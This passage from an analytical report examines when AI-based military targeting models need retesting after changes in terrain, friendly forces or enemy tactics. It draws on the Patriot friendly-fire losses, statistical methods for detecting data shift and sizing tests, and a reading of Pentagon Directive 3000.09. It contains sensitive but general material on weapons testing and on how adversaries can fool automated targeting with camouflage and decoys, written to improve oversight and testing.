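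The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found several contributory causes. The computer's criteria were "very broad" because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and reflected the known Iraqi threat. The crew's training had also focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms.

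The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. A simpler IFF code, which all coalition aircraft used, might have identified the jet, but nobody had loaded that code into the battery's equipment. Much of the battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about nearby air traffic. The official American account, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributes the misidentification to the transponder.

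If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The Ministry of Defence says they had about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led a study of the losses for the Army.

After this loss, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. In April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the officer in charge at the battalion ordered the batteries to "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to have them prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched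 for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

According to US Central Command, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. If Hawley is right instead, a test of how well the computer distinguished aircraft from missiles could have missed the fault, because the track did not correspond to a real object.

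US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, a precision of 82 percent. The coalition flew some 41,000 sorties, so it lost one aircraft this way for every 20,500 sorties, a false-alarm rate far lower than any in the examples above. The Defense Science Board (2005) noted that with 60 Patriot fire units deployed, there were potentially millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even very improbable failures could cause a loss. The amount of traffic does not explain why these two aircraft in particular were hit.

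The board also found that the Patriot's software, displays and operating rules seemed "a poor match" for the conditions. The Army had trained operators to trust a largely automatic system, which suits a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Army then used Safeguard's logic at much lower altitudes, in more crowded airspace, without thinking hard enough about the difference.

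The Iraqi air force was grounded, so there was never any reason to fire at an airplane, as the physicist Theodore Postol argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. But a rule against firing at aircraft would not have saved the two friendly planes that Patriots shot down, because the Patriots had classified both as missiles.

According to Hawley, a series of earlier operational tests had shown that the Patriot's engagement logic sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers didn't fully correct this, and crews didn't learn about it in training. The Army assumed that operators would catch the mistakes, but no test had checked whether they could. In a briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened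 operators' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

For fiscal year 2006, the Pentagon's operational test office reported in *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* that the Army had still not followed the office's advice to test the Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft. The Army also lacked a second simulator, which it needed to test a whole battalion against realistic numbers of targets and friendly aircraft. Hawley found that simulated friendly-fire losses like those of 2003 were still far too frequent during a major test that year.

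The problem continued after the Patriot's old software was replaced. On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi cruise missile, and narrowly missed a second F/A-18. Both crew members ejected safely. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation, which found faults in the ship's IFF and data link. The investigation also found that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it commanded. A retesting trigger for changes in friendly forces should therefore cover new arrivals and regroupings on one's own side, as well as new allies.

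### An enemy who adapts

Enemy forces can change their behavior to exploit a model's weaknesses, whereas changes in terrain, season or civilian traffic don't happen because of those weaknesses. An enemy who learns that a model performs badly in snow, for example, can plan to operate in snow. Suppose a model detects 95 percent of targets in each of nine equally common conditions and 40 percent in a tenth. Its expected detection rate is 89.5 percent if the conditions occur by chance, but 40 percent if the enemy can choose the tenth condition every time.

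An enemy can also keep a change in tactics secret. A force knows when it has moved to a city, but it may learn of a new enemy tactic only after the tactic has worked. The results of a retest may also soon be out of date, because the enemy can adapt again to the developers' fixes.

In the formula, camouflage lowers the detection rate, while decoys add non-targets that the model is especially likely to mistake for targets. Say the enemy at the invented front line puts out 100 decoys, and the model labels them as targets as often as it does real ones. It now correctly labels 95 real targets, mislabels 95 decoys and raises the same 9 false alarms as before, so its precision falls from 91 to 48 percent. Recall is still 95 percent, so a test that counted only the real targets found would show no change. The same loss of precision can have very different consequences, because striking a decoy wastes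 a munition, while acting on a false alarm in a city may kill civilians.

There is little public evidence about how large these effects are in war. The radar and thermal studies described earlier varied conditions that do not react to the model, so their results can't be used to estimate the effects of an opponent's actions. Press coverage such as Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* warns only in general terms that hostile forces could try to fool automated targeting with misleading data.

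New enemy equipment can make narrow criteria unreliable. Broad criteria, like those in the Patriot's computer, offer some protection against a missile that nobody expected the enemy to have, but they misidentify more friendly aircraft as missiles. Criteria that fit only the known Iraqi missiles might have spared the Tornado, but they could have missed a newly acquired missile. A force that narrows its criteria in this way needs to review them whenever the enemy's arsenal changes, and it needs suitable targets to test them on. The Patriot's test plan required a flight test against a realistic anti-radiation missile, but by late 2006 the Army had not carried it out because the one suitable target had gone to a higher-priority project.

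### Signs that should prompt a retest

A force knows about some triggers for retesting without measuring anything, such as orders to enter a city, the arrival of an ally with different vehicles, or intelligence reports of new enemy equipment. It has to detect other changes by looking for signs in the model's output.

The share of objects that the model labels as targets, s, is the easiest sign to record. If b is the base rate of real targets, d is the share of real targets that the model labels as targets, and f is the share of other objects that it labels as targets, then s = d × b + f × (1 − b), so b = (s − f) ÷ (d − f). *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) tests a more refined method on standard image sets. All such methods assume that each kind of object still looks as it did in training.

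When targets are rare, even a small departure from that assumption greatly distorts the estimate. If the true false-alarm rate in the invented city were 1.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the estimated base rate would be about 2 in 1,000, twice the real one. An enemy can also distort the estimate by using camouflage. If camouflage halves the detection rate at the front line, the formula gives about half as many targets as before, just as it would if half of them had left. An unexplained drop in target labels should therefore prompt a check by other means, such as a second type of sensor or a patrol.

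Confirmed labels are better evidence, but they are scarce once a system is in use, even in hospitals, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). Estimates made without labels are still coarse. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, the better of two methods usually came within 0.1 of a radar detector's true error rate. An estimate that close would reveal a collapse in accuracy, but 0.1 is ten times the false-alarm rate in the city example.

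Alarms that depend on labels are also less reliable when targets are rare. In one experiment in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, the share of positives fell to 5 percent and the meaning of the data later changed. A monitor that tracked F1, a score combining precision and recall, detected the later change in only 3 to 19 percent of runs. So when a model moves to a place where targets are rare, the lack of an alarm from such a monitor is weak evidence that the model still works.

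Operators can supply some of the missing labels. If they reject a growing share of the model's alerts, its precision is probably falling. Missed targets never appear among the alerts, so someone must also check a sample of the objects the model did not flag and review the model's output for each place where an unseen enemy opened fire.

Near misses deserve the same attention as losses. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriots in automatic mode nearly engaged friendly aircraft during the 1991 Gulf War because of classification errors. The Army left that war confident in the automatic mode and was still using it in 2003.

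## How large must a difference be, and how much testing is enough?

The Pentagon's directive does not quantify "substantially differ". Testers can measure the difference by comparing images from the new environment with images from the old tests. This comparison needs no labels and can begin with the first drone flight. Testers can also remeasure the model's error rates, but only if they know what is actually in each new image.

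### A classifier that tells old data from new

Testers can compare images from the old and new environments by training a second model, called a domain classifier, to tell them apart. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes the procedure. Testers train the classifier on half the images from each environment, labeled only "old" or "new", and have it sort the rest. If the two environments produce the same kinds of image, the classifier can only guess and will be right about half the time. A binomial test then shows whether a higher score could be luck.

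The domain classifier needs a fair amount of data. Rabanser and colleagues altered small pictures of handwritten digits, animals and vehicles in many ways, such as adding noise or rotating them. The classifier detected 21 percent of these changes with 100 new images and 67 percent with 10,000.

If a rule required retesting after any statistically significant difference, whether it applied would depend partly on how many images the testers had. The classifier that told one week's road tests from another's was 53.4 percent accurate, which would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level with about 590 held-out examples. With 10,000 examples, 51 percent accuracy would be enough. Accuracy is a better measure of the difference's size, because more data makes it more precise without steadily raising it.

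Testers can also use the score to estimate the most that the targeting model's accuracy could change. If the best possible classifier is right a share *a* of the time, the total variation distance between the two sets of images is 2*a* − 1. The model's accuracy cannot change by more than that distance, as long as the correct label for any given image has not changed. A score of 53.4 percent gives a limit of 6.8 percentage points. The true limit may be higher, because the classifier that testers train may be worse than the best possible one. A model could also miss every target without exceeding the limit if targets make up less than 6.8 percent of objects.

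### A statistical distance

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of images without training a classifier. Testers first use a neural network to turn each image into a short list of numbers. They then calculate the similarity of every pair of images as exp(−*d*² ÷ σ), where *d* is the distance between the two lists and σ is a scale, which Rabanser and colleagues set from the typical distance in the data. Identical images score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. The squared discrepancy is

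MMD² = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the average similarity were 0.60 within the old set, 0.62 within the new set and 0.45 between the two, MMD² would be 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.32. To see whether chance could produce a value this large, testers randomly reassign the images to the two sets many times and recalculate MMD² each time.

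A value of 0.32 means little by itself because it depends on the network and the scale. To solve this, Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, draw 20 batches from the old data and measure how far each lies from the whole. They then express the distance of new data as a multiple of that ordinary variation.

In the experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, a simpler method, which compared the original model's scores on old and new images one class at a time, worked best overall. It detected 70 percent of shifts from 1,000 images, so a force could get a reasonable shift detector from the targeting model's own output. However, any method that condenses images can discard the feature that changed, and the researchers do not offer theirs as a defence against an adversary. Camouflage that leads the model to classify a tank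 as a bush also gives the tank the scores of a bush, so comparing scores could miss it.

### Counting combinations that nobody tested

Testers can use combinatorial coverage to find the conditions their old tests lacked, which they can't learn from a distance measure. Combinatorial coverage comes from software testing and counts how many combinations of settings a set of tests has tried. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), at Virginia Tech and the US standards institute NIST, adapted it to compare datasets for machine learning.

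Testers describe each image by conditions such as terrain, season and time of day, and sort continuous values such as brightness into a few bins. They then list every pair of values that occurs in each dataset. Set-difference coverage is the number of pairs found only in the new data, divided by the total number of pairs in the new data. If the old tests included snow by day and desert by night, snow at night counts as a new pair, even though the old tests covered both snow and night. Testers can count triples or larger combinations in the same way.

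Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues describe an example with aerial images in *ATTL*. The task was to decide whether a picture 20 pixels square contained an airplane. The researchers used 21,151 pictures from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. They described each picture by 12 properties, the average and variance of six colour measures, and sorted each property's values into three bins. Pairing each bin with "plane" or "no plane" gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs. The northern pictures contained 67 of these and the southern ones 60.

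Eight of the 67 northern pairs (12 percent) were missing from the south, but only one of the 60 southern pairs (2 percent) was missing from the north. A model trained on southern pictures was 98 percent accurate in the south but 92.19 percent accurate in the north. A model trained on half as many pictures from the north did not lose accuracy in the south. These results are encouraging evidence for the measure, but they come from one pair of regions, and the properties were colour statistics rather than conditions a commander would recognise.

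Coverage also helps to choose which new images to label. When Ahamed and colleagues added 395 northern pictures that filled gaps in coverage to the training set, accuracy in the north rose to 96.47 percent. Adding 879 randomly chosen pictures instead raised it to 96.15 percent. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison favours the gap-filling pictures. Each test used the remaining northern pictures, so adding the unfamiliar ones to the training set also removed them from the test.

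The usefulness of a coverage figure depends on which conditions it includes. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes a way to find out which conditions affect a model's performance. Researchers remove one condition at a time from the training data, train a new model and compare its results on images with and without that condition. For aircraft in satellite images, image resolution, landscape type and time of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and camera tilt affected neither.

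The evidence that season matters is weak. Slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give a p-value of 0.038 for its effect on recall. This was one of ten such tests on precision and recall, and ten independent tests would produce at least one value below 0.05 about 40 percent of the time by chance alone. The values for landscape were below 0.001. The result for camera tilt can't be applied to radar, where a change of viewing angle was among the most damaging changes.

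Lanus and Freeman also point out that the early coverage measures record only whether a combination occurs. One picture of a tank in snow at night counts as much as 1,000 such pictures, though a model is unlikely to learn much from just one.

### Why distance is not harm

Guan and Zhou tested a model that detects tumours in microscope images. Their reference was a set of images from three hospitals with the same type of scanner, and they measured how far images from two other hospitals, each with a different scanner, were from it. By one measure, MMD, the distance was about 25 times its ordinary variation at both hospitals. The model's AUC, a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect, fell by about 0.25 at one hospital and rose slightly at the other. By another measure, Mahalanobis distance, the hospital where AUC rose was about twice as far from the reference as the one where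 it fell.

Distance measures reflect every change in the images, including changes that don't affect the model's output or that make its task easier. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) makes the same point about models for tabular data, and notes that such measures are unsigned, so they don't show whether performance got better or worse.

The measured distance between two environments can be small even when the model fails in the new one. Suppose one object in 100 is a tank, and the enemy repaints every tank so that the model misses them all. Recall falls to zero, but the distance barely changes because the other 99 percent of objects look the same as before. Even when a shift affected 10 percent of the images, the best method that Rabanser and colleagues tried detected it only 54 percent of the time from 1,000 images.

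If an ally brings T-72s like the enemy's, the distance between the old and new inputs may be exactly zero. *Available Guardrails* (2026) finds that comparing inputs gives no corrective signal in such cases.

Greater distance sometimes goes with greater harm. In *TabMF* (2026), a learned measure of distance had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the loss of accuracy across nine prediction tasks. But nine points are few, and *Severe but Harmless* (2026) cautions that a correlation across datasets does not establish that distance ranks the effects of shifts within one deployment. A force that wants to know whether the forest or the town will hurt its model more needs evidence about shifts within its own deployment. A large distance is therefore a good reason to check labelled examples, though a small distance is weak grounds for skipping that check.

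### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods estimate a model's accuracy directly from unlabelled images. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes one called average thresholded confidence. If a model is right on 90 percent of the labelled old images, testers find the level that its confidence exceeds on 90 percent of those images. If its confidence exceeds that level on only 70 percent of the new images, they estimate that accuracy has fallen to 70 percent. In the paper's experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as earlier methods' estimates.

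Another method, importance weighting, gives more weight to old test images that resemble those common in the new environment. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that the method assumes the relation between images and correct labels stays the same.

No method can do without some assumption of this kind. In an invented example, half the objects in the old region are tanks and half are tractors. Nine in ten tanks look boxy, as do three in ten tractors, and the model labels everything boxy as a tank. It is right 80 percent of the time. In the new region, the share of boxy objects falls from 60 to 36 percent. Testers have no labels there, but they might explain the fall in either of these ways:

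| Assumption | Accuracy in the new region | Share of "tank" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| A boxy object is as likely to be a tank as before (covariate shift) | 83% | 75% |
| Tanks and tractors look as before, but only one object in ten is a tank (label shift) | 72% | 25% |

The unlabelled images are the same in both rows, so no calculation on them can determine which row is right. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without restrictions on the model, unlabelled data determine its accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift allow only one relation between images and labels.

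The assumptions can be hard to spot. One of the methods in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* compares a detector's outputs in the field with the mix of targets and clutter in its training data. If targets are much rarer in the field than they were in training, the method may overestimate the detector's errors because the mix has changed.

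Even good estimates of performance are coarse. In one set of tests with small photographs, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports average errors of 40.2 percentage points for a method based on plain confidence scores and 8.5 points for the best methods. Even the smaller error is nearly as large as a drop in detection from 90 to 80 percent.

A drop in a model's confidence is still a useful warning sign. At the hospital where Guan and Zhou's model did badly, its predictions clustered around 50 percent. But the confidence of the Air Force's experimental program was high while it was mostly wrong, so steady confidence is not evidence that a model still works.

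### How many clean trials are enough

Labelled tests avoid these assumptions. The number of labels needed depends on what testers want to establish. Suppose they want to show that one kind of error, such as a false alarm, is rare. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When testers see none, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. For small *p*, the bound is close to 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testers therefore need 299 trials without an error to show that the rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent. In the invented city where one object in 1,000 was a target, the false-alarm rate had to be about 1 in 11,000, and testers would need about 33,000 trials without a false alarm to demonstrate that.

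To detect a loss of performance takes fewer. Suppose a model used to find 90 percent of targets and the force wants to know if it now finds only 80 percent. Testers choose a 5 percent risk of a false alarm about the model, and an 80 percent chance (the test's power) of noticing the fall if it is real. The usual approximation is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

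By an approximate calculation, about 69 labelled targets are enough to detect a fall from 90 to 80 percent with 80 percent power. By an exact calculation, 69 targets give 75 percent power, with 12 or more misses counted as evidence of a fall, and 80 percent power requires 78 targets. Detecting a fall from 90 to 85 percent takes 253 targets, because halving the difference makes the required sample almost four times as large. Passing such a test does not prove that nothing has changed, because a test with 80 percent power fails to detect one in five real falls of the size it was designed to find.

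All these figures assume independent trials, and video frames of one tank are far from independent. If there are *m* frames of each vehicle and the results for frames of the same vehicle have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent trials is the total number of frames divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 30 frames of each of ten vehicles and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 frames are equivalent to about 19 independent trials.

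### Testing combinations of conditions

The number of combinations to test grows quickly as conditions are added. Four terrains, four seasons, three sensors and day or night make 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 96 combinations. Testers can instead choose a smaller set in which every pair of conditions occurs at least once. That takes 16 combinations, since there are 16 pairs of terrain and season and each combination covers only one of them.

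| What testers want to establish in each combination | Trials per combination | All 96 combinations | 16 combinations covering all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 1%, no errors seen | 299 | 28,704 | 4,784 |
| Error rate below 0.1%, no errors seen | 2,995 | 287,520 | 47,920 |
| Detection has not fallen from 90% to 80% | 69 | 6,624 | 1,104 |
| Detection has not fallen from 90% to 85% | 253 | 24,288 | 4,048 |

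Even the full design is less strict than it appears, because each bound covers only one combination. A model with an error rate of exactly 1 percent everywhere would still pass in about five of the 96 combinations by chance. The design would also reject good models. A model with an error rate of 0.1 percent would make about 29 errors in 28,704 trials, so it would almost certainly fail in at least one combination. Testers can allow for this by accepting one error in a combination, but they then need 473 trials there to support the same 1 percent bound.

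The argument for testing only pairs of conditions comes from ordinary software, where most failures involve few settings at once, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) explains. The smaller design leaves 80 of the 96 combinations untested and covers at most 64 of the 128 possible triples of conditions. It tests woodland in winter only once, with one of the three sensors and either by day or by night, so it may well miss a thermal camera failure that occurs only in winter woodland at night.

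*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measured how much such designs miss for models that answer questions about photographs. The study altered both the picture and the wording of the question, in 400 combinations. For two of the models, 26 to 29 percent of the questions that passed under each alteration alone failed under some combination. Sets of 25 tests that covered all pairs found, on average, only 53 and 57 percent of these questions. Fewer than 0.6 percent of the combined tests on these questions failed, so the smaller sets may still give a fair idea of average accuracy, but they are much worse at finding the particular case that fails.

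Results from older models can help testers choose which combinations to test. Wan and Wang ranked combinations by how often they had made other models fail, and 25 tests chosen this way found about 80 percent of the vulnerable questions. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) instead uses tests with one or two changes to predict the results for three or four simultaneous changes. Its error was below 7 percent, but that figure is for accuracy averaged over many combinations, and an average can hide one bad combination among many good ones.

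Testers should also be careful with the overall score from a pairwise design. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) warns that test sets chosen for their combinations are not representative samples. The 16 combinations give summer desert as much weight as winter woodland, even if the force will fight only in winter woodland. To predict how the model will perform for that force, testers should weight each result by how often the force expects to meet those conditions.

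### Where the labels can come from

A force about to enter a new theatre may have no labelled images from it. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* describes this difficulty for radar, where nobody knows when or where an uncooperative target will appear, and people have to confirm one by checking by hand, comparing several sources or analysing the records afterwards.

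Non-targets are easier to find than targets. If a force flies its sensors over a district that it knows contains no enemy vehicles, anything the model labels a target is a false alarm. A few flights over a busy road could supply thousands of trials, though traffic far behind the lines may differ from traffic near the fighting.

The force can collect images of targets by driving its own vehicles through the new terrain and logging their positions, which labels the images automatically. It can do the same with captured or borrowed enemy equipment. But sixty-nine passes by one captured tank would test only that tank, with its particular paint and fittings. Testers can also use similar ground at home or simulated images, but then they have to show that the substitute resembles the theatre, which raises the same problem of relating distance to harm.

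When analysts have time to label only a few images from the field, Rabanser and colleagues suggest starting with those that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new. If the model does well even on these, the shift is probably harmless. They found that this required labeling only one in every 100 to 1,000 images. Because these are the least familiar images, the model's accuracy on them may understate its average accuracy.

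Battle damage reports are a poor source of labels because they cover only what the force attacked. At the invented front line, the model correctly labels 95 of 100 real targets and mislabels 9 other objects as targets, so its precision is 91 percent. If operators reject 6 of the 9 false alarms and strike everything else, a perfect set of reports will show 95 correct strikes out of 98, or 97 percent, and will omit the five targets the model missed. If camouflage then cuts correct detections from 95 to 48 and nothing else changes, recall will fall by about half, but the reports will show 48 correct strikes out of 51, or 94 percent, a drop of only about three points.

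Real damage reports are also incomplete. A burnt-out vehicle may be hard to identify from the air, and a unit that assesses its own strikes has a reason to see the target it expected. No public study seems to compare a targeting model's accuracy as judged from damage reports with its accuracy on an independent sample. Reports of wrong strikes are still valuable as warnings, but to estimate recall or the false-alarm rate, testers need to choose a sample of objects without regard to what the model labelled or what the force attacked.

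## What do US policy and the law of war require when conditions change?

For American weapons, the duty to order a test when conditions change comes mainly from Directive 3000.09, whose latest published version dates from January 2023. The law of war separately requires a check that new weapons are lawful, but it is less clear whether an old weapon needs another check when it is used in a new place.

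### Triggers in Directive 3000.09

The first version of the directive, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and amended in 2017, required new tests after changes to a weapon but had no equivalent rule for changes in the weapon's surroundings. The department added such rules in 2023, and four main passages of the directive now require action after a change.

| Rule | Change that triggers it | Weapons covered | What must follow |
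|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review (1.2.c, 4.1.a) | Algorithms, missions, environments, target sets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved | Modified versions of autonomous weapons that passed an earlier senior review | New approval before development and again before fielding |
| Monitoring (2.9.b, 3.d) | The weapon's design or operational environment | All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | More testing, where confidence in the weapon requires it |
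| Testing of changes (3.c) | The system itself, including its software | All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Tests that critical safety features still work |
| Commanders' duty (2.12.a) | None named | All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Use consistent with the weapon's design, testing and approval |

The monitoring rule is the most useful for a force that moves, because it applies even if nobody has altered the weapon. It requires the weapon's owner to monitor the weapon to maintain "sufficient confidence" that it will avoid unintended engagements and resist outside interference. The directive doesn't define sufficient confidence or require commanders to stop using the weapon during testing.

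The monitoring rule also focuses on unintended engagements rather than missed targets. A move from the front line to the invented city, where most alerts are false, clearly threatens unintended engagements. But if snow made a model miss half the enemy's tanks without causing more false alarms, the rule would give the weapon's owner little reason to retest, even though the brigade relying on it might be overrun. Elsewhere the directive requires tests to show that weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments", which would cover missed targets, but the monitoring rule does not repeat that standard.

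For weapons that need senior review, three top officials must also verify before fielding that a monitoring regime is in place for changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use". This list fits the known failures better than the general rule does. "Data inputs" would cover a new thermal camera or a software update that sharpens edges, and "use" would cover a Patriot battery that runs for 100 hours at a fixed site.

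The directive also holds weapons that use AI to the department's ethical principles, one of which requires testing within "explicit, well-defined uses" throughout a system's life. Practice may fall short. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by GAO, the congressional auditor, which found that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included target recognition.

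### What "substantially differ" means

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for leaving key terms ambiguous. "Substantially" is a clear example, because the directive attaches no figure to it. The second condition in the senior-review rule may matter more. The weapon must differ "so as to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved", so whether it needs senior review depends on how officials wrote the earlier approval.

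If officials approved a weapon for use against armoured vehicles on land, a version intended for northern forests would arguably fall within that approval, however badly its model performed there. If they approved it only for open desert in daylight, the forest version would fall outside the approval, and the only remaining argument would be over whether forest differs substantially from desert. A programme office that wants to avoid a second review therefore has a reason to ask for a broad approval the first time.

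An official who has to interpret "substantially" today has no published decisions to use for comparison. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. The outlet reasoned that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or some had received waivers. Some weapons may have been required to undergo review since then.

The wording also doesn't specify what reviewers should measure. It calls for comparing algorithms, missions, environments, targets and countermeasures, but doesn't mention performance. To an official, a switch to another radar band probably looks more substantial than a slightly steeper flight path. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, however, a steeper angle reduced performance far more than a change of band. An official who judged by the apparent size of the change would therefore send back the weapon with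 the new band and miss the one with the steeper flight path.

### An unmodified weapon in a new theatre

If a brigade takes an approved autonomous weapon from the desert to a forest without altering it, the weapon may need a new senior review, depending on how one reads the directive.

One argument for a new review is that the directive's list of changes includes missions, environments and enemy countermeasures. These are not parts of a weapon, so listing them seems odd if only hardware or software changes count. The directive also waives a new review only when an earlier approval covers the weapon, and an approval for use in the desert arguably doesn't cover use in the forest.

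The stronger case is that moving an unmodified weapon already in service to a new environment doesn't trigger another review under the directive. The rule applies to "modified versions" of approved weapons, and the parallel passage in section 4 applies to "a variant of an existing weapon system". Both call for a review before formal development and another before fielding, which the directive defines as making a weapon available for operational use or placing it into such use. A weapon already in service has passed both points. The list of environments would still matter for a variant with small changes that the department intends for a very different place.

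Another passage supports this reading. Some weapons are exempt from senior review as long as forces use them in certain ways, such as defending a base. Combatant commanders must ensure that nobody has "employed or modified" a weapon to operate outside those ways without specific approval. That wording covers unmodified weapons, and the drafters could have used it for a change of environment but did not.

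So an unmodified weapon sent to a new theatre probably doesn't need a new senior review. Its owner must still monitor the change, and its commander must still use it consistently with its testing. If the tests covered only desert, a commander would struggle to justify using the weapon in a forest. But the directive doesn't tell that commander whom to ask, or how closely the forest must resemble the test range. The three senior officials who approved the weapon for the desert may never learn that it was moved.

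The same gap exists when an enemy adapts. If the enemy repaints its tanks, the expected countermeasures change without any change to the weapon, so this triggers monitoring and perhaps testing, but probably no new approval.

### Software changes and operating states

Section 3 of the directive covers changes made to a system after initial operational test and evaluation, the realistic trials a new weapon normally goes through before full production. Any such change requires "appropriate" testing to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. The 2012 version prescribed a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to check that a change has not broken what used to work. The 2023 version instead calls for the department's best available methods, including simulation where feasible.

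Testers must also look for new operating states. The directive defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. A simple weapon might have states for searching, tracking and attacking, and a table called the state transition matrix would describe how it can move between them. If a software update lets the weapon go from searching to attacking without tracking, the matrix has changed, and the Pentagon's operational test director may order new operational tests of the whole system.

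This scheme suits hand-written software better than neural networks. When developers retrain a targeting model on pictures of snow, its millions of parameters change, but the weapon still searches, tracks and attacks in the same order, so a tester who compared the two matrices would find no difference. The general rule on changes still applies, because retraining changes the system. But that rule requires proof only that critical safety features still work, and the directive leaves unclear whether telling a tank from a tractor is one of those features.

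The directive also creates an incentive not to retrain a model. It calls for models that developers can quickly reprogram on new data, and officials must confirm before fielding that this is possible. But if developers retrain a desert model for the forest, the new version must undergo testing, whereas if they leave it alone, the owner need only monitor it and decide whether more testing is necessary, even though the unaltered model may well be more dangerous than the retrained one.

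### Weapons exempt from senior review

The directive exempts four classes of weapon from senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator selects. The second is weapons that select and engage materiel targets under an operator's supervision to protect bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or massed attacks. The third is supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft. The fourth is weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to materiel targets.

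A Patriot battery that defends an air base against missiles would probably fall into the second class and so would not need senior review today. The failures of 1991 and 2003 involved this kind of weapon, and they are among the best-documented cases of a weapon used in conditions its testers had not prepared it for.

All four classes remain subject to the directive's testing section and monitoring rule, but they are exempt from senior review. That review includes verifying, before fielding, that a regime exists to monitor for change, so no senior official has to confirm this for an exempt weapon.

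Officials are currently under pressure to approve exempt weapons quickly. In a November 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons protect bases and so fit an exemption. The memo still requires legal reviews, which go through the legal adviser of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. But an officer who holds a weapon back to test it at a new base, with different birds and air traffic, may now have to record the delay as a risk.

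The directive may not cover some targeting models. It does not apply to systems that are not weapons, or to unarmed platforms. It does apply to weapon systems that point out possible targets to an operator, so it covers a model built into a missile launcher. A model like Maven's, which marks possible tanks on an analyst's screen before anyone has chosen a weapon, is harder to place. If the directive does not cover such a model, none of its triggers apply, and the drop in accuracy that Bloomberg reported for snow would not require retesting under the directive.

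### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

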